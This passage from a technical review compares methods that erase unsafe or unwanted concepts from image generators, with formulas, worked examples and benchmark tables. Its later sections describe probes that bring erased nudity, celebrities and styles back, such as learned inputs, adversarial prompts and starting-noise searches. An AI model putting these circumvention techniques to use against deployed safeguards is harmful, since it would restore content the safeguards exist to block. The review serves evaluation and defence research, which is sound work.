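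The supply of data makes the contrast sharper. Expert text on a dangerous subject may be scarce and expensive, and O'Brien and colleagues hope this scarcity will provide much of the protection. Ordinary pictures of people, weapons or paintings are easy to find. Protein sequences are also mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding them out of their estimate.

Finally, the studies define recovery differently. An image model succeeds if it produces one convincing picture in a handful of attempts, while a language model has to answer a long list of questions correctly, which is much harder. Text prediction, the measure used by Glarou and Jaggi, is probably the easiest of the three, because a model can improve quickly by picking up the vocabulary and format of medical articles before it learns much medicine. This could explain much of the gap between 100,000 tokens in their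 study and 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, although the models also differed greatly in size and training. A fair comparison between images and text would need the same kind of measure for both, such as how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one on the same task.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Rathi and Radford, and Maiwald and colleagues, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size, because unfiltered models improve more as they grow. Closing the gap also took more computing in larger protein models, from about 4 units at 650 million weights to between 14 and 24 at 3 billion. But Glarou and Jaggi's filtered language models needed no more text as they grew ninefold, and the largest needed slightly less than the smallest.

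## How model editing works, and how it does under ordinary prompts

Developers can also edit a finished model, which takes seconds to hours, depending on the method. After most edits, the model still responds to a prompt that names the unwanted concept but draws something different.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

The best-known edit is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method with which Gandikota and colleagues push the prompted prediction to the other side of the unconditional one. It needs the concept's name but no pictures. The developer makes two copies of the denoiser, freezes one and trains the other. In each round, the copy in training generates a partly denoised image from the concept's name. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, with and without the name, and the program combines the two predictions into a target:

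target = ε\*(*z*, *t*) − η × [ε\*(*z*, *c*, *t*) − ε\*(*z*, *t*)]

Here ε\* is the frozen copy's prediction, *z* is the partly denoised grid, *t* is the noise level, *c* is the encoded name of the concept, and η sets the strength of the edit. The term ε\*(*z*, *t*) is the unconditional prediction, and the difference in brackets is what the name adds to the picture. Training then adjusts the second copy to bring its prediction for the name closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of this training.

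In the earlier example, where the prompt raised the prediction from 0.20 to 0.30, the target is 0.10 when η = 1 and 0.00 when η = 2.

The result depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, while ESD-u changes only the other layers, which help to form a picture whatever the prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, pictures in other artists' styles also lost some of their character. ESD-x mostly affected prompts that included Van Gogh's name. They recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude pictures contain no reference to nudity.

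### Unified Concept Editing

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents UCE, a method that calculates the new weights directly, without training. UCE changes two matrices in each cross-attention layer. The key matrix helps determine which parts of the picture respond to a word, and the value matrix determines what the word contributes there.

The developer supplies a list *E* of concepts to erase, each with a replacement, and a list *P* of concepts to preserve. The replacement for an artist's name might be "art", and for nudity it is an empty prompt. UCE then looks for the matrix *W* that gives each erased concept the output of its replacement and leaves the outputs of the preserved concepts alone, with the smallest total squared error. The solution is

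*W* = (Σ<sub>*E*</sub> *v*ᵢ\* *c*ᵢᵀ + Σ<sub>*P*</sub> *W*ₒ *c*ⱼ *c*ⱼᵀ) × (Σ<sub>*E*</sub> *c*ᵢ *c*ᵢᵀ + Σ<sub>*P*</sub> *c*ⱼ *c*ⱼᵀ)⁻¹

*W*ₒ is the original matrix. The vector *c*ᵢ is the list of numbers the text encoder produces for a concept in *E*, and *c*ⱼ is the same for a concept in *P*. The target *v*ᵢ\* is *W*ₒ times the vector of the replacement. The sign Σ means a sum over the list, ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. The inverse exists only if the vectors on the two lists together cover every direction in the space. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which describes a variant that sets many of the weights to zero, explains that an extra term in the sum guarantees that the inverse exists.

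### A worked example in two dimensions

Real text vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show what UCE does. Suppose *W*ₒ is the identity matrix, so every output equals its input. The developer wants to send the concept (1, 0) to its replacement (0, 1) and preserve (0.6, 0.8). The first bracket of the formula is then a matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (1.48, 0.64). The second bracket, before it is inverted, has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25).

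| Input | Role | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | To erase | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | To preserve | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | On neither list | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.95) |
| (0, 1) | Replacement | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| (−1/3, 4/3) | On neither list | (−1/3, 4/3) | (1, 0) |

The first two rows show the edit doing exactly what the developer asked, and the next two show its side effects. The input (0.8, 0.6) could represent a concept nobody thought to list, and its output has moved a good way towards the replacement. The replacement has moved too, and only multiples of (0.6, 0.8) stay where they were. A real model has many more dimensions, so most unrelated concepts can stay roughly in place.

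If (0, 1) is added to the list of concepts to preserve, no two-by-two matrix can meet all three requirements, so the formula returns a compromise that meets none of them. The erased concept now goes to (0.18, 0.82). The concept at (0.6, 0.8), which the first edit preserved perfectly, now goes to (0.30, 1.10). Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, compare this with fitting a line to scattered points, where the best line may pass through none of them. The problem can also arise in real models. In one experiment with UCE, the two lists contained 1,000 artists in total, more than the 768 numbers in each of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors.

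The last row of the table shows why redirecting a word may not delete the concept. The input (−1/3, 4/3) now produces (1, 0), the old output of the erased concept. UCE does not change the layers that turn this output into a picture, so they should respond to it as before. A real model has many cross-attention layers, and an input would have to produce the old output in all of them at once. Probes can test whether such an input exists.

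### MACE and other edits

MACE, from 2024, combines closed-form edits with small added modules. Each module is a pair of thin matrices whose product MACE adds to a weight matrix. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a pair with an inner width of 4 has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. MACE trains one module for each concept. A separate program marks where the concept appears in generated pictures, and training weakens the link between the concept's words and those regions. MACE then merges all the modules into the model with another closed-form calculation. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same training step but shares one module among related concepts, such as different birds.

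Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the weights to make the denoiser worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept, so the model becomes less likely to generate them. The error has no upper limit, so a developer who continues for too long can ruin the whole model.

A task vector does something similar by subtraction. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept, measures how far each weight moved, and moves the original weights the opposite way:

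edited weight = original weight − α × (fine-tuned weight − original weight)

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, setting α = 1 gives an edited weight of 0.47. Both methods normally need pictures of the unwanted concept, so a developer could not legally apply them directly to CSAM. They can also degrade a picture without changing its subject. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of DUO, a related method that trains the denoiser on preferences between pictures.

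SalUn is designed to limit the damage by changing fewer weights. It calculates how strongly each weight affects the model's error on the concept, then changes only the weights with the largest effects. This works well only if the concept depends on weights that have little effect on other concepts.

Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. Its training data pairs unsafe images and captions with similar safe ones (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025, *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*). Training moves the encoder's output for an unsafe caption towards its output for the matching safe caption, while other loss terms preserve its output for harmless captions. In the controlled experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, Safe-CLIP cut unsafe outputs by about a third. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model with Safe-CLIP can put the ordinary CLIP encoder back, because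 the denoiser still accepts that encoder's output.

More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures and training favours those with a high score. In *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026), half of the score comes from a classifier that detects pornography. The other half measures how well the picture matches a description of it from which the program has deleted sexual words, and whether it shows a clothed person. When Han and Li used the safety score alone, the pictures became safer but followed their prompts less well. The edit takes about 12 hours of graphics-processor time. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to erase content, in newer models.

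### What the standard prompts measure

The usual safety test is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts from users that Schramowski and colleagues assembled. It covers seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Many of the prompts lead to unsafe pictures without explicitly asking for them. Researchers generate a picture from each prompt and count what a detector flags. With a nudity detector, Gandikota and colleagues found exposed body parts in 796 of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 17 per cent, and in 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data.

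Han and Li repeated the test with several edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a detector called NudeNet that counts body parts separately. Its totals include feet, bellies and armpits, which many people would not call nudity, so the table separates them from the rest. RECE extends UCE by also erasing inputs that still produce the concept after the first edit.

| Model | Chests, genitals and buttocks | Feet, bellies and armpits | Total |
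|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 435 | 375 | 810 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 191 | 294 | 485 |
| 1.4 with ESD | 65 | 68 | 133 |
| 1.4 with MACE | 24 | 93 | 117 |
| 1.4 with RECE | 23 | 69 | 92 |
| 1.4 with ForceForget | 10 | 28 | 38 |

All four edits removed more nudity than the filtering behind Stable Diffusion 2.1 did. MACE did only slightly better than ESD in total, but it left about a third as many of the more explicit body parts. It greatly improved on the unedited model but did not remove all of the nudity.

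A low count from NudeNet doesn't mean that a model's pictures are acceptable. DuMo, another erasure method, cut NudeNet's total to 45. But when Han and Li used Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images in general, it flagged 33.1 per cent of DuMo's pictures for the sexual prompts, compared with 35.6 per cent for the unedited model. Either much of what Q16 flagged in these pictures is not nudity, or many of the flags are false alarms.

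The choice of prompts also affects the measured rate. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also used I2P and NudeNet, with the same detection threshold as Han and Li, and reported a nudity rate of 52 per cent for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Han and Li's 810 body parts came from at most 17 per cent of their pictures. Sun and colleagues' rate is probably higher because they used only the prompts most likely to produce nudity. In their test, UCE cut the rate to 24 per cent and MACE cut it to 21 per cent. These figures can usefully be compared with the 52 per cent, but not with other studies' results.

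### Broad concepts

Erasing a named character is easier than erasing violence, because violence can take many forms. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows pictures in which existing methods removed blood but left gunfights and riots. It also gives results for ESD on I2P, taken from an earlier paper. ESD cut the rate of inappropriate images from 40.1 to 6.3 per cent for violence prompts and from 54.5 to 16.4 per cent for sexual prompts. For illegal activity, the rate fell only from 19.4 to 16.7 per cent. A crime may look ordinary in a picture, so it is hard to say what an edit should remove.

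Pham and colleagues try to cover more of a concept by erasing it in many contexts. To erase a celebrity, they use prompts such as the name followed by "waving", rather than the name alone, and pair each with a similar prompt about an unnamed man. Adding this to existing methods improved a GPT-based score for erasing celebrities by about half. Pham and colleagues say the approach also helped to preserve other concepts, because a name in context overlaps less with neighbouring concepts than the name alone does. A representative set of contexts for violence or hate would be harder to write.

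### A hundred people in 4.3 seconds

If researchers tested only for the erased concept, an edit that ruined the model would pass. So they also check whether the model can still generate images of other things. The usual measures are a score for how well images match their captions, recognition rates for concepts the edit should not have affected, and FID, which compares generated images with real ones.

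Sun and colleagues, whose own method is called OCE, ran a demanding test of this kind by erasing up to 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. They then generated 500 pictures of the erased celebrities and 500 pictures of 100 others, and used a face-recognition program to identify the faces.

| Method | Time to erase 100 | Erased people recognised, after erasing 10 | Others recognised, after erasing 10 | Erased people recognised, after erasing 100 | Others recognised, after erasing 100 |
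|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| ESD | 30 minutes | 9.8% | 34.9% | 18.8% | 24.2% |
| UCE | 2.1 seconds | 2.5% | 90.9% | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| RECE | 25 seconds | 0.3% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| MACE | 30 minutes | 1.9% | 96.7% | 8.0% | 91.6% |
| OCE | 4.3 seconds | 0.6% | 96.9% | 3.4% | 94.4% |

RECE's perfect score for erasing 100 people is misleading because the edited model could rarely draw the other celebrities either. Its FID on everyday scenes was 140, compared with 18 for OCE. UCE left more than half of the people it was meant to erase recognisable. The two-dimensional example would suggest such failures, since a longer list creates more constraints that a single matrix can't satisfy.

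The result seems to conflict with the UCE paper by Gandikota and colleagues, which reports that UCE can erase 100 artists before the damage becomes serious. But that test measured only the quality of ordinary scenes, not whether all 100 styles had gone. FID was 15.1 after 100 artists, close to the original 14.5, and jumped to 72.4 after 500.

OCE is also a closed-form edit, but it rotates the weights instead of adding a correction to them. In a small demonstration, the model still drew a cat after Sun and colleagues halved its cross-attention weights. Rotating a whole layer slightly turned the cat into something else, while rotating each column of the matrix separately spoiled the picture. They concluded that the weights' direction encodes the meaning and that the angles between them have to stay the same. OCE therefore applies one rotation to each layer, chosen to turn the erased concepts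 away from their old outputs while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

The 4.3 seconds apparently exclude a three-second calculation on ordinary captions, which a developer can do once and reuse for every edit. Even so, OCE is about 400 times faster than MACE and did better on both measures. But a rotation can always be reversed, so the edited layer still contains all the information in the original. The test also used only five prompt templates with the celebrities' names, so it shows that the names no longer work but not whether descriptions of the same people still do.

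### Which other concepts suffer

Erasing one concept from a model mainly damages similar concepts. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs and musical instruments. They erased one concept at a time and generated 500 pictures of each of the others. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but hardly affected most vehicles or buildings. Pictures of oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The unedited model drew these two correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, so concepts that a model already draws poorly may be especially fragile. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same pattern, but its fragile concepts were bell cotes and projectors.

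They also tested seven kinds of replacement. Replacing a concept with a synonym did the least harm to other concepts but often failed to erase it. Replacing it with an empty prompt or an unrelated concept erased it but did more harm to other concepts. The best replacement was a closely related concept, such as another breed of spaniel. Such a replacement is harder to find for unsafe content, since the concepts closest to an unsafe one may be unsafe too.

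Standard tests of image quality can miss this damage because they use everyday scenes. Chatthee and colleagues found that existing methods could preserve these scenes, but that preserving close neighbours, such as Will Smith after erasing Barack Obama, remained unsolved. Damage to neighbours can also accumulate. Tu and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion got worse at drawing people in general as they erased more celebrities.

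Nudity is particularly hard to erase without side effects because it overlaps with every picture of a human body. After erasing it with each method, Han and Li asked the models for pictures of 110 celebrities. The celebrities were recognisable in 90.7 per cent of ForceForget's pictures, but MACE failed to reproduce their appearance. In the test by Sun and colleagues, however, MACE had erased 100 celebrities and preserved others very well. How well a method preserves other concepts evidently depends on what it erases.

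Zhang and colleagues address the problem with their double projection method. UCE trades the two lists off against each other, but this method allows only changes that leave the outputs of the preserved concepts exactly as they were, then erases as much as it can within that limit. However, a long list of preserved concepts can prevent any edit. If the developer in the two-dimensional example preserved both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the matrix couldn't change at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore preserve only a small set of related concepts, or the main directions of a larger set. Preservation still isn't perfect in practice, partly because the text encoder mixes each word with its position and with the words around it.

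### Newer image models

Nearly all these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Researchers still use it because earlier results are available for comparison and because it takes little compute to run, the reason Chatthee and colleagues give. Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 differ in two ways that matter for editing.

First, they use flow matching, so the denoiser predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy grid should move to become a picture. The original version of ESD is incompatible with such models because it predicts noise, and both Zhang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues call ESD incompatible with them. But the method can be adapted. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a method that replaces the noise predictions in the ESD formula with velocities and adds a term to reduce the model's attention to the concept's words. Chatthee and colleagues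 ran a version of ESD on FLUX.

Second, FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers. Its attention layers process words and parts of the picture together, so the matrices that UCE normally changes don't exist in the same form. Zhang and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues, instead edit layers that process the text before the model combines it with the picture.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls. They erased one kind at a time, then used an image classifier to check the pictures.

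| Model | Method | Erased object recognised | Fall in recognition of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 85.9% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Double projection | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
| FLUX | None | 90.6% | – |
| FLUX | UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
| FLUX | Double projection | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

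Double projection worked about equally well on both models, but UCE left on average three times as much of the erased objects on FLUX. With UCE on FLUX, five of the ten objects disappeared completely, but golf balls were still recognisable in 76 per cent of pictures and petrol pumps in 73 per cent.

In a smaller test of erasing Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse from FLUX, Chatthee and colleagues found that UCE left the erased concept recognisable in a third of the pictures, mainly because it failed on Mickey Mouse. ESD removed all three, but it changed pictures of other concepts, such as Donald Duck, more than five times as much as UCE did, as measured by CMMD, the overall difference between sets of pictures. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* found that UCE also achieved little on Stable Diffusion 3.

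A method that works on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore worth testing on a newer model, but its results on 1.4 are a poor guide to how well it will do on the newer one. General patterns, such as damage to neighbouring concepts, are more likely to carry over than the measured rates. Sun and colleagues show convincing FLUX pictures after erasing single characters, styles and people with OCE, but their test with 100 celebrities used only the older model.

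### Offensive words inside pictures

Newer models also create problems that Stable Diffusion 1.4, which spells badly, hardly has. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 can draw readable text on a sign or T-shirt, including slurs. Kumar and colleagues inserted 437 offensive words into 218 harmless descriptions, such as a panda holding a sign, and all five newer models they tested drew the words. The safety classifier that came with Stable Diffusion flagged only 27 to 46 per cent of the pictures. A program that read the text in each picture and passed it to a toxicity classifier flagged 91 per cent of FLUX's pictures but only half of those from SDXL, which spells less well.

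The team then retrained the CLIP text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 so that each offensive word gave nearly the same output as a similar harmless one. They used 337 of the words for training and kept 100 for the test. One of their measures, an F1 score, compares the letters in the picture with those in the requested word, with 100 for a perfect match. The score fell from 92.6 to 69.1 for offensive words and from 90.0 to 60.0 for harmless ones, so by this measure the edit did more damage to the text it was supposed to preserve. Safe-CLIP lowered the score for offensive words further, to 60.1, and lowered the score for harmless words less, to 65.8.

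Kumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their edit targets offensive text, based on another measure. It finds the stretch of text in the picture closest to the requested word and counts the letters that would have to change to match it. The count rose from 1.0 to 3.05 for offensive words and only from 1.7 to 2.45 for harmless ones. The two results may both be right, because this measure ignores any extra text. The harmless word may often still be there, surrounded by stray letters, which would be some progress but still a poor result for the user. A count of changes across all the text in the picture rose by about 4.6 for both kinds of word.

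### Picture inputs, video and unified models

Many image models also accept a picture as a starting point, and edits that work by redirecting words can fail when a picture is supplied. Han and Li tested models edited to remove nudity by having them modify 800 generated pictures of nude adults. Only 12.4 per cent of the results were free of nudity with ESD, 8.4 per cent with MACE and 28.6 per cent with RECE, compared with 87.2, 91.0 and 60.6 per cent when the starting picture showed no nudity. ForceForget reached 96.4 per cent with the nude pictures, so the weakness can be avoided. But the test used a single text prompt, and only one starting picture without nudity. A service could also check uploaded pictures with a classifier.

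Unified models, which handle text and images in one network, lack some of the features that the standard edits rely on. Some are autoregressive, meaning they build a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) explains that MACE can't be applied to such models because it relies on the steps of a diffusion model. UCE can in principle work in any model with the right kind of cross-attention layers. Models such as HiDream-O1-Image have no separate text encoder for Safe-CLIP to replace, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their edit does not directly apply to newer autoregressive models. Methods based on the model's outputs, such as ESD or a reward, are easier to adapt because they don't depend on a particular layer.

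Zhang and colleagues list extensions of concept erasure to autoregressive and text-to-video models. Erasure is harder to evaluate in video because an action such as an assault may be clear only from a sequence of frames. A detector that checks single frames, as NudeNet does, could miss unsafe content that a viewer would notice, making the erasure look successful.

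## Looking for an erased concept without changing the model

In the two-dimensional example of UCE, an unlisted input still produced the erased concept's old output. Researchers have searched real models for such inputs since 2023. More recently, they have tried other ways to bring a concept back without changing the weights.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five edit the weights, including ESD and UCE, and two steer generation, including Safe Latent Diffusion. The researchers changed only the input, replacing the concept's name with a learned input, a list of numbers that is fitted to example pictures and need not match any real word. The table gives averages over all seven methods.

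| Concepts | Measure | Unedited model | After erasure, ordinary prompt | After erasure, learned input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | Recognised by a classifier | 77.9% | 9.9% | 57.9% |
| Two film actors | Recognised by a classifier | 90.9% | 8.2% | 67.1% |
| Artists' styles | Similarity rated by people, 1 to 5 | – | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Nudity | Average count of exposed body parts | 99.8 | 26.2 | 170.9 |

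The last count exceeds the unedited model's, probably because the learned input was a direct request for nudity and many of the standard prompts are not. Pham and colleagues concluded that all seven methods could be "fully circumvented", which slightly overstates the result, since the learned input never brought back churches or English springers with one of the edits, Forget-Me-Not. But learned inputs worked in most cases, and later researchers have generally treated resistance to unusual inputs as part of the test.

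### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues suggest that edits work in two ways. In avoidance, the edit stops the prompt from guiding the model towards the concept, though the model can still draw it. In destruction, the prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but the model has become so unlikely to draw it that it produces something similar instead.

To tell the two apart, they erased ten kinds of object and three artists' styles with seven edits, then tried several probes. Two probes vary the input, one with a learned input and the other with an adversarial prompt. In a third, the original model begins a picture and the edited model finishes it. A fourth adds extra noise during generation, so that the picture strays further from its usual path, and keeps the most promising of several attempts. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept.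 The last column shows how often it recognised the concepts that the edit should have left alone.

| Edit | Concept's name | Learned input | Adversarial prompt | Begun by original model | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
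| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The probes reveal differences among the seven edits, all of which look successful when tested only with the concept's name. UCE and both versions of ESD behave like avoidance, since the concept returns under every probe. Gradient ascent behaves like destruction, since the erased concepts almost vanished. General damage can't fully explain this, because the model edited by gradient ascent still drew other concepts recognisably 52.2 per cent of the time, about a third less often than the unedited model's rate of about 78 per cent.

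The images that replaced the erased concept support the same conclusion. As Lu and colleagues made the edits stronger, models edited with gradient ascent or the task vector tended to produce one consistent substitute. Models edited with the two versions of ESD produced a wide variety of pictures, as a model does when it has no useful prompt to follow.

Some edits fit neither description. When the original model did the first fifth of the steps, rather than the first tenth as in the table, recognition rose from 3.2 to 21.2 per cent for STEREO but only from 1.1 to 3.2 per cent for gradient ascent. The model edited with the task vector resisted learned inputs but could fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably.

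That last result comes from a fifth probe, which hides the middle of a picture and has the edited model fill it in. The recognition rates from this probe, between 61.7 and 69.1 per cent for all seven edits, are of little use because the hidden square covers only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier also saw the rest. A more informative score measures how well the filled-in part alone matches the concept's name. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

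### Features borrowed from the original model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) present SAE-Audit, a method that varies the numbers passed between the denoiser's layers during generation while leaving the prompt and the weights unchanged. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses those numbers as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands.

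The researchers train the autoencoder on the original model. They then give the original and edited models pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene. They pick a few dozen features that respond to cats in the original model but much less in the edited one. While the edited model generates a picture, they add the original model's average response on those features. They make the same addition for every prompt and test it on kinds of scene they did not use to choose it. As a control, they add the same amounts to randomly chosen features.

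They applied this to six edits and 13 concepts, and 67 of the 78 combinations had enough cases in which the original model drew the concept and the edited one did not. A combination counted as recovered if the concept appeared at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and a statistical test supported the difference. The researchers tried two rules for choosing which layers to change, and 40 of the 67 combinations were recovered under at least one of them.

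| Concepts | Combinations tested | Recovered under either rule | Average rate under the better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 21 | 68% |
| Nudity | 5 | 5 | 66% |
| Artists' styles | 19 | 5 | 24% |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 | 17% |

Random features brought the concept back in only about 2 per cent of pictures. All five style recoveries were of Seurat, whose dots are easy to reproduce as a texture, and none were of Monet.

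These figures probably overstate how well the probe works. Counting success under either rule gives it two chances, and Shi and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because they made some choices after seeing test results. In the main experiment, the recovery rate for cats erased with UCE was 76 per cent. When the researchers rebuilt that test and fixed every choice in advance, cats appeared in 7 of 48 pictures, and in none when they used random features. The original model produced cats in only 21 of 48 pictures from the same prompts, because this time the researchers kept the prompts on which it failed. The probe therefore restored about a third of the original ability, a real effect but a much smaller one than in the main experiment.

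A classifier can also recognise an object from fragments. It recognised a bicycle in every test picture for four of the edits, but repeated bicycle frames often filled the picture and the person in the prompt was missing. Human judgments are therefore useful, though they cover only cats erased with UCE. Three raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures with the chosen features and in 2 of 20 with random ones. In 10 of the 20 pictures with the chosen features, they agreed that the rest of the scene was also right.

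The one trial on a newer model, FLUX, is inconclusive. After an edit erased English springers, the classifier found them in 6 of 48 pictures without the probe, 8 with random features and 11 with the chosen ones.

### Finding a concept or supplying it

All these probes except the extra noise and some prompt searches give the model information about the concept. The learned input comes from pictures of it, and the unfinished picture and the borrowed features come from a model that can still draw it. If the model then draws a cat, the information needed to draw it may have come from the probe rather than the model.

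Shi and colleagues added their cat features while the edited model was responding to prompts for dogs. A classifier found a cat in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 of 40 when they added random features. The cat features can therefore act as a request for a cat, as well as unblocking one. The edited model still has to turn those features into fur and ears, which suggests that it kept some of its ability to draw cats, but the researchers say that how much information remains in the model is unresolved.

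The objection is strongest for probes that vary the starting noise. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, took pictures of erased concepts and found starting noise from which an edited model would generate them again. They succeeded with nine erasure methods and six concepts. They also checked whether the noise was so unusual that a model would hardly ever start from it. On their scale, 1 means the noise is no more unusual than the noise for ordinary photographs, and they illustrate good erasure with a score of 43. The highest score for any edited model was 2.49.

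They infer that erasing a concept completely may be impossible. However, Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so the noise has room to encode the picture itself. A probe that starts from the picture could store it in the noise and recover it even from a model that retains nothing of the concept.

*TINA* (2026) introduced a probe that searches for starting noise with an empty prompt. In *TINA+* (2026), published later that year, its developers Xiang, Zhang and colleagues reported a serious flaw. The probe could reproduce recognisable pictures of Taylor Swift even from an untrained denoiser with random weights. In normal generation, the overall size of the numbers in the grid changes predictably, so they added a constraint that penalises paths on which it falls far too low. In the three examples they show, the untrained network then no longer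 produced a face that a detector identified as the singer, while the probe still worked on edited models.

This rules out the crudest form of the objection, but a stricter control than an untrained network would be a model that has learned to draw faces in general and has never seen this face. In 2023 Pham and colleagues ran a control closer to that for their learned inputs. They trained two small models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's data. Learned inputs worked much less well for the missing digit. They also worked less well in Stable Diffusion for concepts that its training data probably lacked. The evidence from learned inputs is more convincing than the evidence from starting noise, both because of these results and because a learned input has hundreds of numbers instead of thousands, so it can hold less information about a picture.

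Comparing edits under the same probe also helps show whether the probe alone produces the concept. Lu and colleagues gave every edited model the same kind of unfinished picture, and the concept appeared in 42.7 per cent of the finished pictures with UCE and 1.1 per cent with gradient ascent. The unfinished picture was therefore not enough by itself, and the difference must lie in the models. In SAE-Audit, adding the right features brought the erased concept back in 40 per cent of pictures under the better rule, while adding the features of a different concept did so in only 4 per cent, so a general disturbance was not enough either.

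A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. SAE-Audit brought back Van Gogh's style in at most 12 per cent of pictures after ESD-x, yet a learned input did so in all of them. Learned inputs also failed to bring back Monet's style. But when the researchers used a cruder method, adding the average difference between the original model's responses with and without the concept, a classifier recognised Monet in 88 per cent of pictures after ESD-u, though these tended to have the brushwork without the composition. Lu and colleagues likewise show churches that came back after gradient ascent and STEREO only when they added noise, although both kinds of input search had failed. Shi and colleagues conclude that a negative result never guarantees that the concept is gone.

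### Edits trained to resist probes

Several newer editing methods, including RECE, use probes as part of the erasure. STEREO alternates between searching for inputs that still produce the concept and erasing what it finds, and AdvUnlearn trains the model against adversarial prompts.

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven probes to compare these with its own edit, also called VisualErase. The table shows the share of pictures containing recognisable nudity. The prompt-search column gives the highest rate among five such probes, and the last column gives FID on everyday scenes, where lower is better.

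| Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompt searches | Learned input | Starting noise (TINA+) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35.6% | 70.5% | 3.5% | 42.4% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2.5% | 20.0% | 46.5% | 39.0% | 13.6 |
| RECE | 0.8% | 4.9% | 21.8% | 41.5% | 14.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 0.7% | 49.3% | 44.9% | 15.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 47.5% | 15.7 |
| VisualErase | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5 |

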